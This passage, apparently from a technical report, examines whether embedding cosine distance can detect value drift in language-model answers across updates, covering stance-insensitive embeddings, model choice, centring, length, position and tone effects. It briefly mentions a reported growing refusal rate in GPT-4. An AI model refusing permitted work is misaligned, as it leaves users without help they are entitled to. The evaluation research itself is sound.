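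Similarly, Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used people's votes on each topic to find the dimensions that predicted agreement. Along those dimensions, the reworded opinion was closer to the original than the reversed one was in 81% of cases, compared with 48% for plain cosine. An embedding may therefore contain a change of values that the usual drift score barely reflects, though these methods need examples of agreement or opposition to learn from.

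### Finding arguments for one side

Many recent embedding models accept an instruction about what kind of text to look for. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested whether such an instruction makes a model respond to stance. Each query consisted of a claim and a short instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", and the program returned the arguments whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the query's. It returned as many arguments as there were correct ones, so a perfect embedding model would return all of the correct arguments and no others.

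The researchers tested BGE-Large, Instructor-XL and Qwen3-Embedding-8B on 71 claims held out of training, with 295 supporting and 303 attacking arguments in total. A program that always found the right claim but chose sides at random would return an argument for the wrong side about half the time.

| Embedding model, before fine-tuning | Right claim, right side | Right claim, wrong side | Wrong claim |
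|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% | 38.1% | 19.9% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% | 45.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |

BGE-Large has the lowest rate of wrong-side arguments only because it often returned arguments about a different claim. Among its arguments about the correct claim, 48% were on the wrong side, close to the chance level of about 50%. The figure was 46% for Instructor-XL and 40% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, even though the query stated which side to find.

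To see which words affected the result, Sparacino and colleagues removed the words of each query one at a time and recorded the change in cosine. For the untuned Qwen model, words from the claim accounted for 75% of the total change and words from the instruction for 25%. The instructions had only three to five words, which may explain part of this gap.

A second measure isolated the effect of stance words, such as "supporting" or "attacking". Removing them should raise the query's similarity to arguments on the wrong side, because the query no longer specifies a side. For the untuned Qwen model, the similarity rose by only 0.036 on average.

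The researchers then fine-tuned the embedding models on other claims. Each training example contained a query, an argument on the requested side and one on the opposite side of the same claim. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of wrong-side arguments fell from 39.7% to 2%. Removing the stance words now raised similarity to wrong-side arguments by 0.238 and lowered similarity to right-side ones by 0.199.

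This gain came with a loss of topic accuracy, which Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. On a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of arguments with the requested stance but about the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for the Qwen model and from 7.5% to 22.6% for Instructor-XL. The training examples only contrasted two sides of the same claim, so they did little to teach the models to keep different claims apart.

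Adding arguments about other claims to the training set reduced this side effect, and so did adding artificial arguments that reversed the stance but kept most of the wording. On a larger set of 750 claims, the two changes lowered the Qwen model's share of arguments with the right stance but the wrong claim from 11.7% to 7.8%. Adding arguments about other claims also improved Instructor-XL's topic accuracy, but raised its share of wrong-side arguments back up from 17.5% to 31.4%.

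The failure also occurs when a program can compare two texts word by word instead of compressing each into one vector. Sparacino and colleagues tested a reranker, a program that reads the query and the argument together and scores how well they match. Applying it to the untuned Qwen model's results lowered the rate of wrong-side arguments only from 39.7% to 38.5%, and applying it to the fine-tuned model's results raised the rate from 2% to 35.3%. Training that rewards relevance to a topic seems to produce the same bias in both kinds of program.

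All these results concern retrieval with an instruction, whereas a drift score compares two answers and normally uses no instruction. Applying the findings to drift scores is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because an embedding model that can barely separate the two sides when the query names one is unlikely to separate them well without an instruction. The loss of topic accuracy might matter less for drift scores, since the old and new answers respond to the same question.

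### Earlier work on distance between opinions

Older text measures also had this problem. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (Gurukar, Ajwani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "In this debate, Hillary looked presidential while Trump came across as manipulative". Swapping the two names reverses the opinion but keeps every word and the overall sentiment. On many of the paper's datasets, measures based on word counts and early methods for turning documents into vectors were poor at detecting whether two opinions agreed.

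Their alternative first lists the subjects in each text and gives each one a polarity, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. It then matches subjects across the two texts and averages the differences:

opinion distance = (1/2n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here n is the number of matched subjects, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the polarities that the two texts assign to subject i. In the debate example, Clinton's polarity changes from +1 to −1 and Trump's from −1 to +1, so the distance is (2 + 2)/4 = 1, the maximum. The method improved accuracy on labelled data by up to 20% over measures of text similarity, stance and sentiment. It relies on a dictionary of positive and negative words and a fixed list of expressions that reverse them, so it can misread opinions expressed without those words.

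Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *STANCY*, instead trained a network to place opposing texts far apart. Their training penalised the cosine c between a claim and a comment on it as follows:

loss = 1 − c, if the comment supports the claim

loss = max(0, c), if the comment opposes the claim

The ideal distance is therefore 0 for a supporting comment and at least 1 for an opposing one. Adding this rule to an ordinary stance classifier raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 77.6 to 80.0. People scored 90.9. Later researchers used a similar idea to build stance-aware sentence transformers.

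The remaining errors show why detecting the word "not" isn't enough. The comment "Chess is currently not an Olympic sport, but it should be" supports the claim that chess belongs in the Olympics, even though it contains a negation. Another comment opposes the claim without a negation, by pointing out that Olympic sports are supposed to be physical. A reader has to know that chess is not a physical sport to see that the comment disagrees.

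### Reasons, caveats and priorities

Besides a yes or no, a moral answer usually includes reasons, exceptions and a weighing of one value against another, and each of these can change without the others.

People and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Gurukar and colleagues describe two supporters of Brexit, one of whom accepts an economic loss in return for lower immigration while the other expects prosperity and more immigration. In the nurse example, the model might first answer that she should report the mistake because the patient has a right to know, and later that she should report it because the hospital could be sued. The model may now put legal risk ahead of the patient's rights, which would count as value drift even though its advice is the same.

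The distance would probably rise in this case, because the new answer contains different words about a different subject. But it could rise just as much if the new reason were that reporting helps prevent the next mistake, which still puts patients first. The distance therefore doesn't show whether the model's values changed or only its argument for them.

Different verdicts can also come with the same caveats. Suppose an answer of 200 tokens discusses the patient, the colleague and the hospital's rules, and gives its verdict in eight tokens at the end. If the embedding model averages the token vectors, the verdict has a weight of 4%. In an invented case, let u be the average of the other tokens and v the average of the verdict tokens, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Reversing v gives

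cosine = (0.96² − 0.04²) / (0.96² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.9965

The distance is about 0.0035, even though the verdict tokens now point in exactly opposite directions. A real embedding model could give a larger distance, because each token's vector depends on the words around it, so changing the verdict would also change the vectors of other words. Still, the more text the two answers share, the less the verdict is likely to contribute to the distance.

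The hardest case for a measure based on topic is a changed priority between two values that both answers mention. Consider these three answers to a question about whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth:

- Old answer: "Honesty and kindness both matter here, but honesty comes first."
- New answer: "Honesty and kindness both matter here, but kindness comes first."
- Reworded old answer: "Tell the truth, even if it hurts."

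The old and new answers use the same set of words, without a negation or a pair of opposites. The reworded answer shares no words with the old one but recommends the same thing. Neither Cao's test nor the one by Sparacino and colleagues isolates a change like the one from the old answer to the new one. The closest example is the swapped names in the debate, where the difference in meaning comes entirely from word order.

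### When the distance does respond

When people write freely, their opinions and wording tend to go together, so embedding distance reflects values to some extent. Blair and colleagues compared each participant's own statement with other statements they had voted on. Participants approved of the closest fifth of statements about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant fifth.

The researchers also tested whether the four embedding models could predict which of two statements a participant would rate higher. On these natural opinions, the models were correct 58 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much worse on the constructed sets, which suggests that most of their success came from shared wording and subject matter. The same correlation between wording and opinion could help an evaluator if an update changed a model's arguments along with its verdicts,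 but not if the new version changed its verdicts and kept the old phrasing.

A change from a full answer to a refusal should produce a much larger distance than a reversed stance. "I can't help with that" doesn't mention nurses, medicine or loyalty, so most of the topic part disappears. In the simple model, losing the topic gives a distance of 0.88, compared with 0.04 for reversing the stance. This is consistent with the data Jiang and colleagues collected, in which answers to different requests were much farther apart than repeated answers to the same request.

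A drift score could detect a growing unwillingness to answer, such as the one Chen and colleagues found in GPT-4, if the refusals are short and general. A refusal that first restates the problem and discusses why it is difficult keeps more of the topic, so it should be closer to a full answer. An error message or an answer cut off after a few words can also be very far from the old answer, so an evaluator still has to read the responses with the largest distances.

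## How the choice of embedding model changes the result

Two embedding models can give very different distances for the same pair of answers. Switching models can make a drift score several times larger, change which answers seem to have drifted most, and sometimes reverse a conclusion.

### Why cosine distance has no fixed unit

A cosine distance of 0.05 always means an angle of about 18 degrees between two vectors, but how much two texts must differ to produce that angle depends on how the embedding model maps texts to vectors.

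If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines close to 0. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), the typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in an embedding, or about 0.04 for 768 entries. In many models, unrelated texts have much higher cosines because the embeddings point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. One can picture each embedding as the sum of a vector that all texts share and a vector specific to the text. The larger the shared vector, the narrower the range of directions.

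Liu and Shu (2026) measured this in a sample of about 915,000 comments from two political forums on Reddit, in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They used DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and two embedding models trained for sentence similarity, BGE and mpnet. The last column of the table shows a distance of 0.05 as a share of the distance between random comments.

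| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Mean distance of random pairs | 0.05 as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.076 | 66% |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.480 | 10% |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.889 | 6% |

The scale of embedding distances depends more on the embedding model than on the texts. The mean cosines for answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were 0.93, 0.48 and 0.02. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) embedded sentences from scientific texts and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The mean distance between sentences settled at around 0.2 for e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for mpnet.

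These three models still perform about equally well in practice, so a narrow range does not by itself make an embedding model worse, though it can be a warning sign. In DeBERTa's case, a single direction accounts for 99.9% of the average similarity between comments, so very little of the measure reflects what a particular comment says.

### A baseline for each question

Random pairs of texts are a poor baseline for drift because they usually differ in topic, while old and new answers to the same question share one. On Reddit, comments in the same thread were about twice as similar as unrelated comments. In data from Jiang and colleagues, one model's answers to the same request were much closer together than random pairs of answers. A change equal to 6% of the distance between random texts could therefore be large for answers to a single question.

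A more useful scale has two fixed points for each question. The lower one is the noise floor F. The upper one is a reference distance R between answers to the same question that are known to differ, such as answers written to defend opposite verdicts. The score then becomes

relative drift = (D(old, new) − F) / (R − F)

In an invented example, two embedding models process the same answers:

| | F | D(old, new) | R | Excess over the floor | Relative drift |
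|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Wide model | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The raw excess differs by a factor of six between the two models, but with both, the new answers fall a third of the way from the floor (F) to the reference (R). If R is no larger than F, the embedding model cannot separate opposite verdicts from ordinary variation on that question, and the formula gives no meaningful result.

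The baseline texts should also resemble real answers in length and variety. Gao, Xu and colleagues prove that mixing each vector with randomly chosen others brings the vectors closer together on average, and that mixing in more of them strengthens the effect. An embedding model that averages over a long answer does something similar, so a baseline built from single sentences could be too wide for answers of several paragraphs.

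### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Rescaling worked in the example because every distance in the wide model was six times the corresponding distance in the narrow one. It cannot help if two embedding models rank the answers differently by how much they changed. Similarly, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) notes that a correction for anisotropy cannot change the correlation between two tables of cosines if it only shifts and stretches a whole table.

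*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* uses a more flexible correction, an increasing curve that converts cosines into the similarity ratings people would give. This curve also preserves the order of individual pairs. It makes the number easier to interpret, but the ratings come from a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, where topic matters more than stance. Two answers with opposite verdicts could still have a calibrated similarity of 0.8.

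### Do embedding models agree on what changed most?

Recent comparisons find that embedding models agree fairly closely, especially on averages. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used BGE-M3, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and mpnet to score the novelty and diversity of creative texts that language models wrote under 60 conditions. Across conditions, the scores from different embedding models had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 for novelty and 0.87 to 0.98 for diversity. For single responses or prompts, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.94. If drift scores behave similarly, embedding models will agree more about which of several updates changed a model most than about which questions an update affected.

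In two other comparisons, different embedding models also gave similar rankings. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), mpnet gave higher values on some measures than OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, but both produced a similar ranking of competing methods for describing groups of research papers. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) measured how much rewording a prompt changed language models' answers. Three embedding models ranked the language models consistently, with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo drifting more than GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. But all three embedding models belong to the Sentence-BERT family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

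Embedding models that agree closely overall can also disagree about the most extreme cases. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared the ten passages that different embedding models placed closest to a query. The overlap was limited even between models whose embeddings were almost identical by an overall measure. For most pairs of models, the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages across both lists was below 0.5, so the lists had at most six passages in common. Similarly, an evaluator who reads only the ten most changed answers might read a partly different ten after switching embedding models.

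Embedding models also vary in how strongly they respond to a change. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) altered the mix of topics in newsgroup posts and of groups mentioned in online comments by known amounts. They divided the original embeddings into ten clusters and measured how the share of texts in each cluster changed. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI models responded well, though none was consistently the best. Word2Vec, an older method that embeds single words, generally did poorly, and BERT did well in some cases and badly in others. The experiment tested sensitivity to subject matter, so a model that did well may still be insensitive to stance.

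Embedding models can share the same errors, so agreement between them is not evidence that they measure the right thing. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether cosine distance could detect that two solutions to a mathematical problem took different approaches. Two general-purpose embedding models and two designed for computer code all failed once the test went beyond coarse surface differences. In Blair and colleagues' results, mpnet and BGE-large each placed the reversed opinion closer to the original than the reworded one in more than 90% of cases. They must therefore have made this error together in at least 80% of cases, and using one model to check the other would not have revealed the error in those cases.

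### When the direction of a finding reverses

In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) compared how writing by people and by language models changes over the years. They collected 6,086 abstracts, blog posts and news articles by 412 people. For each document, language models wrote a counterpart with the same topic keywords and target length. The researchers averaged the embedding vectors for each author and year, measured the straight-line distance from one year's average to the next, and added up these distances.

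With the embedding model MiniLM, the human author drifted more than the matched language model in 75 to 85% of pairs, depending on the language model. With E5-Large, the human author drifted more in about 68% of pairs on average. With TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words found in few documents, the human author drifted more in only 20 to 33% of pairs.

Cao, Go and colleagues conclude that people change more in meaning while language models change more in vocabulary. On this reading, both results are correct but measure different kinds of change. Noise may also be part of the explanation. The language models had fixed weights and, in the main condition, no memory of their earlier texts, so their apparent drift came only from changing prompts and random variation. Each academic author's yearly "average" was a single abstract, so the method could not separate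 change over time from the usual differences between two abstracts. Compressing the word counts to ten dimensions, compared with 384 for MiniLM, may also have affected the result.

The same reversal could occur when an evaluator compares two updates. If one mainly changed a model's vocabulary and the other its subject matter, word counts and embeddings could rank them differently for drift. Neither ranking would show which update changed the model's values. Evaluators should therefore choose the embedding model before seeing the results and also report scores from at least one unrelated model. Otherwise they could pick whichever model supports their preferred conclusion.

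### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the cosine between learned embeddings can depend on an arbitrary choice. Their proof concerns linear recommender systems, which assign a vector to each user and each item, such as a film. The dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts how much the user will like the item.

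For example, two films might have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of both by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If the first entry of every user's vector is also divided by 3, all the dot products between users and films stay the same, and so do the system's predictions. But the cosine distance between the two films has fallen from 1 to 0.2.

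Whether training allows this rescaling depends on the regularisation, a penalty that discourages needlessly large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item vectors, as in one common method, any such rescaling is an equally good solution. In an extreme case, one solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, which means they are completely dissimilar. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, the cosines are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, which include modern embedding models, but do not prove this.

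*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the proof but attributes the problem to the training method rather than the cosine. If training requires every vector to have length 1, or computes its loss from vectors scaled to length 1, the system can no longer stretch one entry freely. Contrastive training with cosine similarity meets this condition, because stretching an entry would change the cosines and therefore the loss. Scaling the vectors only after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already affected their directions. This limitation applies to DeBERTa when a researcher averages its token vectors and computes cosines, because its developers did not train it for that use.

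Bouhsine's reply removes one source of arbitrariness for most current embedding models, but their cosines still can't be compared across models. BGE and mpnet were both trained for sentence similarity, yet BGE gives random Reddit comments much higher cosines than mpnet does. Bouhsine's proofs show only that training rules out a certain rescaling. They do not establish his further claim that the scores of such models reflect genuine semantic relationships, or that distances reflect stance more than wording.

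### Centring and whitening

Centring and whitening try to correct anisotropy after training. Centring subtracts the average embedding μ of a collection from each embedding x, which removes the vector that all texts share. Whitening also rescales the remaining directions so that each has the same variance and none is correlated with another:

centred: x′ = x − μ

whitened: x′ = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry of the embeddings varies and how the entries vary together. Whitening could in principle make a weak stance direction count for more, but it also enlarges other weak directions, including ones that contain only noise. It also needs many texts. With 768 entries per embedding, 200 answers are too few to estimate Σ in full, and the formula can't be computed without a further adjustment.

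Both methods depend on the texts used to compute the mean, μ. If an evaluator recalculates μ after each update, the scale changes along with the model under study. Computing μ and the covariance, Σ, from a fixed set of reference texts avoids this.

Cosine distance introduces a further problem because it ignores length. After centring, a text close to the average has only a short vector left, and computing a cosine treats this short remainder as equal to a long one. In an invented example, the average embedding is (1, 0, 0):

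| Pair of embeddings | Distance before centring | Distance after centring |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0.1) and (1, 0, −0.1) | 0.02 | 2 |
| (1, 0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0.6, −0.2) | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The first pair is closer before centring but has the largest possible distance afterwards, because centring removes the shared part and leaves only the pair's tiny difference.

Liu and Shu found this effect when they reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received ideas from an AI system. With the original embeddings, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than stories by writers without help, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations across three embedding models. After Liu and Shu centred the vectors and scaled them back to length 1, the same stories appeared less alike under all three models, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. The AI-assisted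 stories were closer to the overall average, so centring left them with shorter vectors, and scaling then enlarged the small differences between them.

Checking several embedding models would not have revealed the error, because the result reversed in the same way with all of them. Liu and Shu recommend measures that stay the same under centring, such as the squared straight-line distance from each story to the average of its group, which recovered the original effect. The corrected drift score ‖ā − b̄‖² also stays the same under centring if the evaluator does not rescale the vectors afterwards, because subtracting μ from both centroids does not change their difference. Its size still depends on the embedding model, so it also needs a baseline for each question.

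### Keeping the instrument stable over years

A drift score that spans several years depends on the embedding model staying the same. An evaluator can ensure this by storing a copy of the model's weights, but not if the model runs only on a provider's servers. If the provider doesn't keep fixed versions available, a change to the embedding model could look like drift in the language model under study.

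A simple check is to embed a small, fixed set of texts again before each measurement and compare the new vectors with the stored ones. The distances between them should be close to zero. If they are not, the embedding model or the software around it has changed.

An embedding model's settings can also change the measured distance. Some models expect a short prefix that describes the task. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) repeated an analysis with the prefix "clustering:" instead of "search_document:". The main relationship kept its direction, but changing the prefix between two measurements could still change the distances. Liu and Shu describe a similar mismatch in an earlier study by Liu. The study's main analysis averaged DeBERTa's token vectors over at most 256 tokens, while a follow-up analysis used the vector of a single special token and a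 limit of 128, so the two results were not on the same scale.

Token limits matter especially for moral answers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that embedding models ignore text beyond a token limit, which varies by model. Suppose a 400-token answer ends with its verdict and the limit is 256 tokens. If an update reverses the verdict but leaves the earlier text unchanged, the distance is zero. An embedding model with a higher limit could detect the change, so two embedding models may disagree simply because one never processed the verdict. Evaluators should check the length of every answer against the limit before computing distances.

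An evaluator may eventually have to replace the embedding model. Vectors from the old and new embedding models are not comparable, even if they have the same number of entries, because the entries represent different things. The evaluator therefore has to embed all the old answers again, which requires the original texts. An archive should contain the full answers alongside the vectors, with a record of the embedding model's version, prefix, token limit and pooling method. Running both embedding models on the whole archive also shows how much of any sudden change in the drift scores comes from replacing the embedding model.

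## Length, tone and formatting

Suppose a model used to answer the question about the nurse in one sentence, telling her to report the mistake because patient safety matters more than loyalty. After an update, it opens with "That's a difficult situation", gives the same reason in bullet points and ends with a reminder to check the hospital's policy. The advice and the priority behind it are the same, but the answer is longer, warmer and laid out differently, so its embedding has moved. Style can change with little or no change in judgement, as when Claude Sonnet 5's comments grew longer in Vasilyev's study.

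### Why text length affects the cosine

Text length affects cosine distance, even though the measure ignores vector length, because added words have their own token vectors, which change the direction of the average. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) shows that appending copies of a text to itself changes the embedding, even though the copies add no information. This happens because a transformer computes each token's vector from the tokens around it.

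Longer texts also tend to have more similar embeddings. In a model with strong anisotropy, the token vectors have a large part in common. Averaging over many tokens preserves this shared part, while the parts specific to single tokens partly cancel out. As a simplified case, suppose that the shared part has squared length M, that the specific parts have squared length S and point in independent directions, and that two texts have n tokens each. Their cosine is then roughly

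cosine ≈ M / (M + S/n)

If S = M, the cosine is about 0.91 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.99 for texts of 150. Tokens in a real text are related, so the specific parts cancel less than the formula implies. As expected, Liu and Shu found that longer comments lay closer to the average direction of all the Reddit comments they studied. The correlation between closeness and the logarithm of length was 0.52 under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE.

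### The same comments at different lengths

Liu and Shu rechecked an earlier study by Liu, which had used DeBERTa to follow two political forums from 2019 to 2025. The earlier study's monthly score was the mean cosine similarity between comments from the same group. Among right-leaning users on AskConservatives, this similarity had been falling, but after December 2022 it rose above its earlier trend by 0.0081. Among left-leaning users on AskALiberal, it changed far less. The result suggested that only conservative discussion had become more uniform after the arrival of ChatGPT. However, the conservative comments had also shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking.

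Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the authors and comments were the same at every length. Between 10 and 150 words, the mean cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE. Under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. The increase of 0.064 under DeBERTa is eight times the effect the original study reported.

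They then ran a placebo test that kept only the lengths, replacing every comment in their sample with a random comment of about the same length from any group and month. In the real sample, the conservative group's shift exceeded the liberal group's by 0.0089. In fifty runs of the placebo, the average difference was 0.0072, or 81% of the real difference.

Longer and shorter replacement comments could still have differed in content, so Liu and Shu also ran a simulation with fixed content. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from a single pool of 8,000, each at least 200 words long, and cut them to lengths sampled from that group's real comments in that month. Every simulated month had the same expected mix of topics and authors. The simulation reproduced 78% of the difference under DeBERTa, 96% under BGE, and all of it under mpnet, where the difference was only about 0.003.

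The same error appeared in a second dataset, where lengths moved the other way. After ChatGPT's release, answers on two technical question-and-answer sites grew longer, from an average of 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. Their similarity under DeBERTa jumped, as if people had begun to write more alike, but the length-only placebo reproduced the whole jump.

The direction of the bias also depends on the embedding model. On these answers, similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, fell with length up to about 40 words under mpnet, and hardly changed under BGE, although BGE had been sensitive to length on Reddit. An evaluator therefore has to test the chosen embedding model on the kind of text being studied. Such checks seem rare. Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of 12 studies comparing embedding similarity across periods had adjusted it for length.

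These experiments measured similarity within groups of comments, mostly by different people on different subjects. A drift score compares old and new answers to the same question, so the 81% and 78% figures do not apply to it. The closest equivalent is a test that compares a long answer with a short version of it.

### Long texts against their own short versions

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) made nearly this comparison. The original texts averaged 116 words and came from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning exercises. A language model expanded each one to an average of 574 words, with instructions to keep all the facts. It also produced a near-copy of each original with one fact or logical relation changed, such as a magnesium surface becoming a beryllium surface.

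With the embedding model F2LLM-v2-80M, the mean distance from the original was 0.173 for the longer version and 0.008 for the near-copy. In 99.6% of 8,327 test cases, the text with the changed fact was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was.

The rewrites also differed in style, so length may not be the only cause. But the gap between the two distances grew with expansion, from an average of 0.12 in the quarter of cases with the least expansion to 0.22 in the quarter with the most. Part of this growth may come from the token limit, because 17% of the longer versions exceeded it and the embedding model ignored the excess.

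Smaller changes in length had less effect in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (Foland, 2025). Foland had a language model write four concise and four wordy paraphrases of each of 490 short paragraphs. Under the embedding model MiniLM, the distance between a paragraph and its paraphrase was typically below 0.1. The distance was roughly constant when the two had similar lengths and rose when the paraphrase was much longer or shorter.

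Foland also tested summaries of 456 longer texts. A language model summarised each text, then the summary, and then the second summary, ending with a single sentence. Each halving of the length multiplied the cosine by about 0.86, which corresponds to a distance of 0.14 at half the original length, 0.26 at a quarter and 0.37 at an eighth. Some of this distance reflects content that the summaries left out. But an update that makes answers much shorter would also remove content, and could produce distances of this size without changing any verdict.

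### Does length itself cause the effect?

Gao, Xu and colleagues argue that the effects attributed to length come mostly from pooling combined with semantic shift, their term for the movement from one idea to another within a text. When an embedding model compresses several different ideas into one vector, they say, the vector doesn't closely resemble any of them. They present this as an alternative to the earlier explanation that the transformer's attention mechanism smooths out more detail as the input grows.

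To separate the effect of length from that of content, they lengthened each sentence in a collection by repeating it up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from elsewhere. With bge-large and scientific texts, repetition brought the embeddings closer together slowly, and adding the following sentences did so faster. Adding random sentences lowered the mean distance about three times as much as repetition did.

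They also derive a formula for the ideal case in which a text's embedding is the average of its k sentence embeddings, each of length 1. If the average distance between two of these sentences is p, the average distance between the whole text and its sentences is

1 − √(1 − p(k − 1)/k)

Suppose a model's old answer was a single sentence, typical of those in its new, longer answer. If the new answer has four sentences and p = 0.4, the expected distance is 0.16. Ten equally varied sentences would raise it only to 0.20. Ten sentences that nearly repeat each other, with p = 0.1, would give about 0.05. On this account, the variety of the added material matters more than the number of words.

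Foland goes further and concludes that length alone is unlikely to shift the cosine much. Foland calculated the correlation between each entry of the embedding and the text's length relative to the original, across 4,410 original and paraphrased paragraphs. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and none exceeded 0.45 in absolute value.

This is weak evidence that length doesn't matter. If the entries carried no information about length, the correlations would have a standard deviation of only about 1/√4410, or 0.015, and about 0.045 even if only the 490 separate paragraphs count as independent. The observed spread is larger, which suggests that many entries contain a little information about length, and the cosine adds up these contributions. Foland's paraphrase test is better evidence, but it supports only the narrower claim that moderate changes in length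 have little effect under MiniLM.

The Reddit results are compatible with Gao, Xu and colleagues' explanation. Cutting a comment from 150 words to ten removes ideas along with words, so the experiment cannot separate the two. Which of the two is the cause often makes little practical difference to a drift score, because a model that writes longer answers usually adds reasons, examples and caveats rather than repeating the same sentence. It does matter when choosing a control, since two answers with the same word count can cover different numbers of ideas.

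### Stock openings and disclaimers

The position of added text also affects the distance. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted Lorem Ipsum, meaningless filler text, into documents from five collections, including reviews, essays and arguments. The table shows the average distance between the original and altered documents when filler made up a fifth of the altered document. It groups the embedding models by how they represent a token's position: with a vector for each position, by rotating the token's vector, or by weakening the attention between distant tokens.

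| How the embedding model represents position | Filler at the beginning | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A vector for each position | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| Rotation | 0.181 | 0.032 |
| Weaker attention over distance | 0.019 | 0.001 |

In the first two groups, filler at the beginning moved the embedding three to six times as far as filler at the end. Removing sentences also had more effect at the beginning than at the end. The earliest sentences still had the most weight after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the pattern does not arise merely because people put important points first. Lee and colleagues suspect it comes from training, in which developers often cut off the ends of long texts.

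*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different test, which compared the embedding of a whole text with the embedding of each part. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the cosine similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

A phrase such as "That's a difficult situation" is ordinary English and fits the rest of the answer, so it may move the embedding less than Lorem Ipsum does. Early text should still affect the embedding more than later text, so if a model gives its verdict at the end, a new greeting could change the distance more than a new verdict.

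A stock passage can also lower the drift score. Consider an invented model with three successive versions. Ignoring any disclaimer, each update changes the answers by a distance of 0.10. The second version adds a disclaimer, and the third keeps it. Suppose the disclaimer makes up 30% of the average that forms the embedding, and its vector is perpendicular to the rest of the answer. The measured distances are

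first update: 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) / √(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.17

second update: 1 − (0.7² × 0.9 + 0.3²) / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.08

The first update appears to have changed the model about twice as much as the second, although the rest of the answers changed equally in both.

### Tone and formatting

Adeola also tested style on DiSC, a collection in which the same content appears in several styles. The average distance between two versions of the same content was 0.21 when measured with F2LLM-v2-80M. This figure combines many kinds of stylistic change, so it does not isolate the effect of tone.

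*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the politeness of prompts to a language model and embedded the paired answers with MiniLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.78, which its researchers interpreted as close to paraphrase. Expressed as a distance of 0.22, the same result could look like substantial drift. An evaluator could estimate how much of that distance comes from politeness by comparing it with the noise floor, which is the distance between answers when the identical prompt is sent twice.

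*When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* treats the distance between answers to reworded prompts as a sign of a change in tone, structure or rhetoric. The average distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo. But distance alone cannot show that only the tone changed. In the study's own example, a medical model becomes more cautious when a user rephrases a question about a scan, which could change both the tone and the content of its answer.

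There is less evidence on hedging and emphasis. Kersting and colleagues' sentence about research grants, where "very well" moved the embedding farther than "not" did, is only one example.

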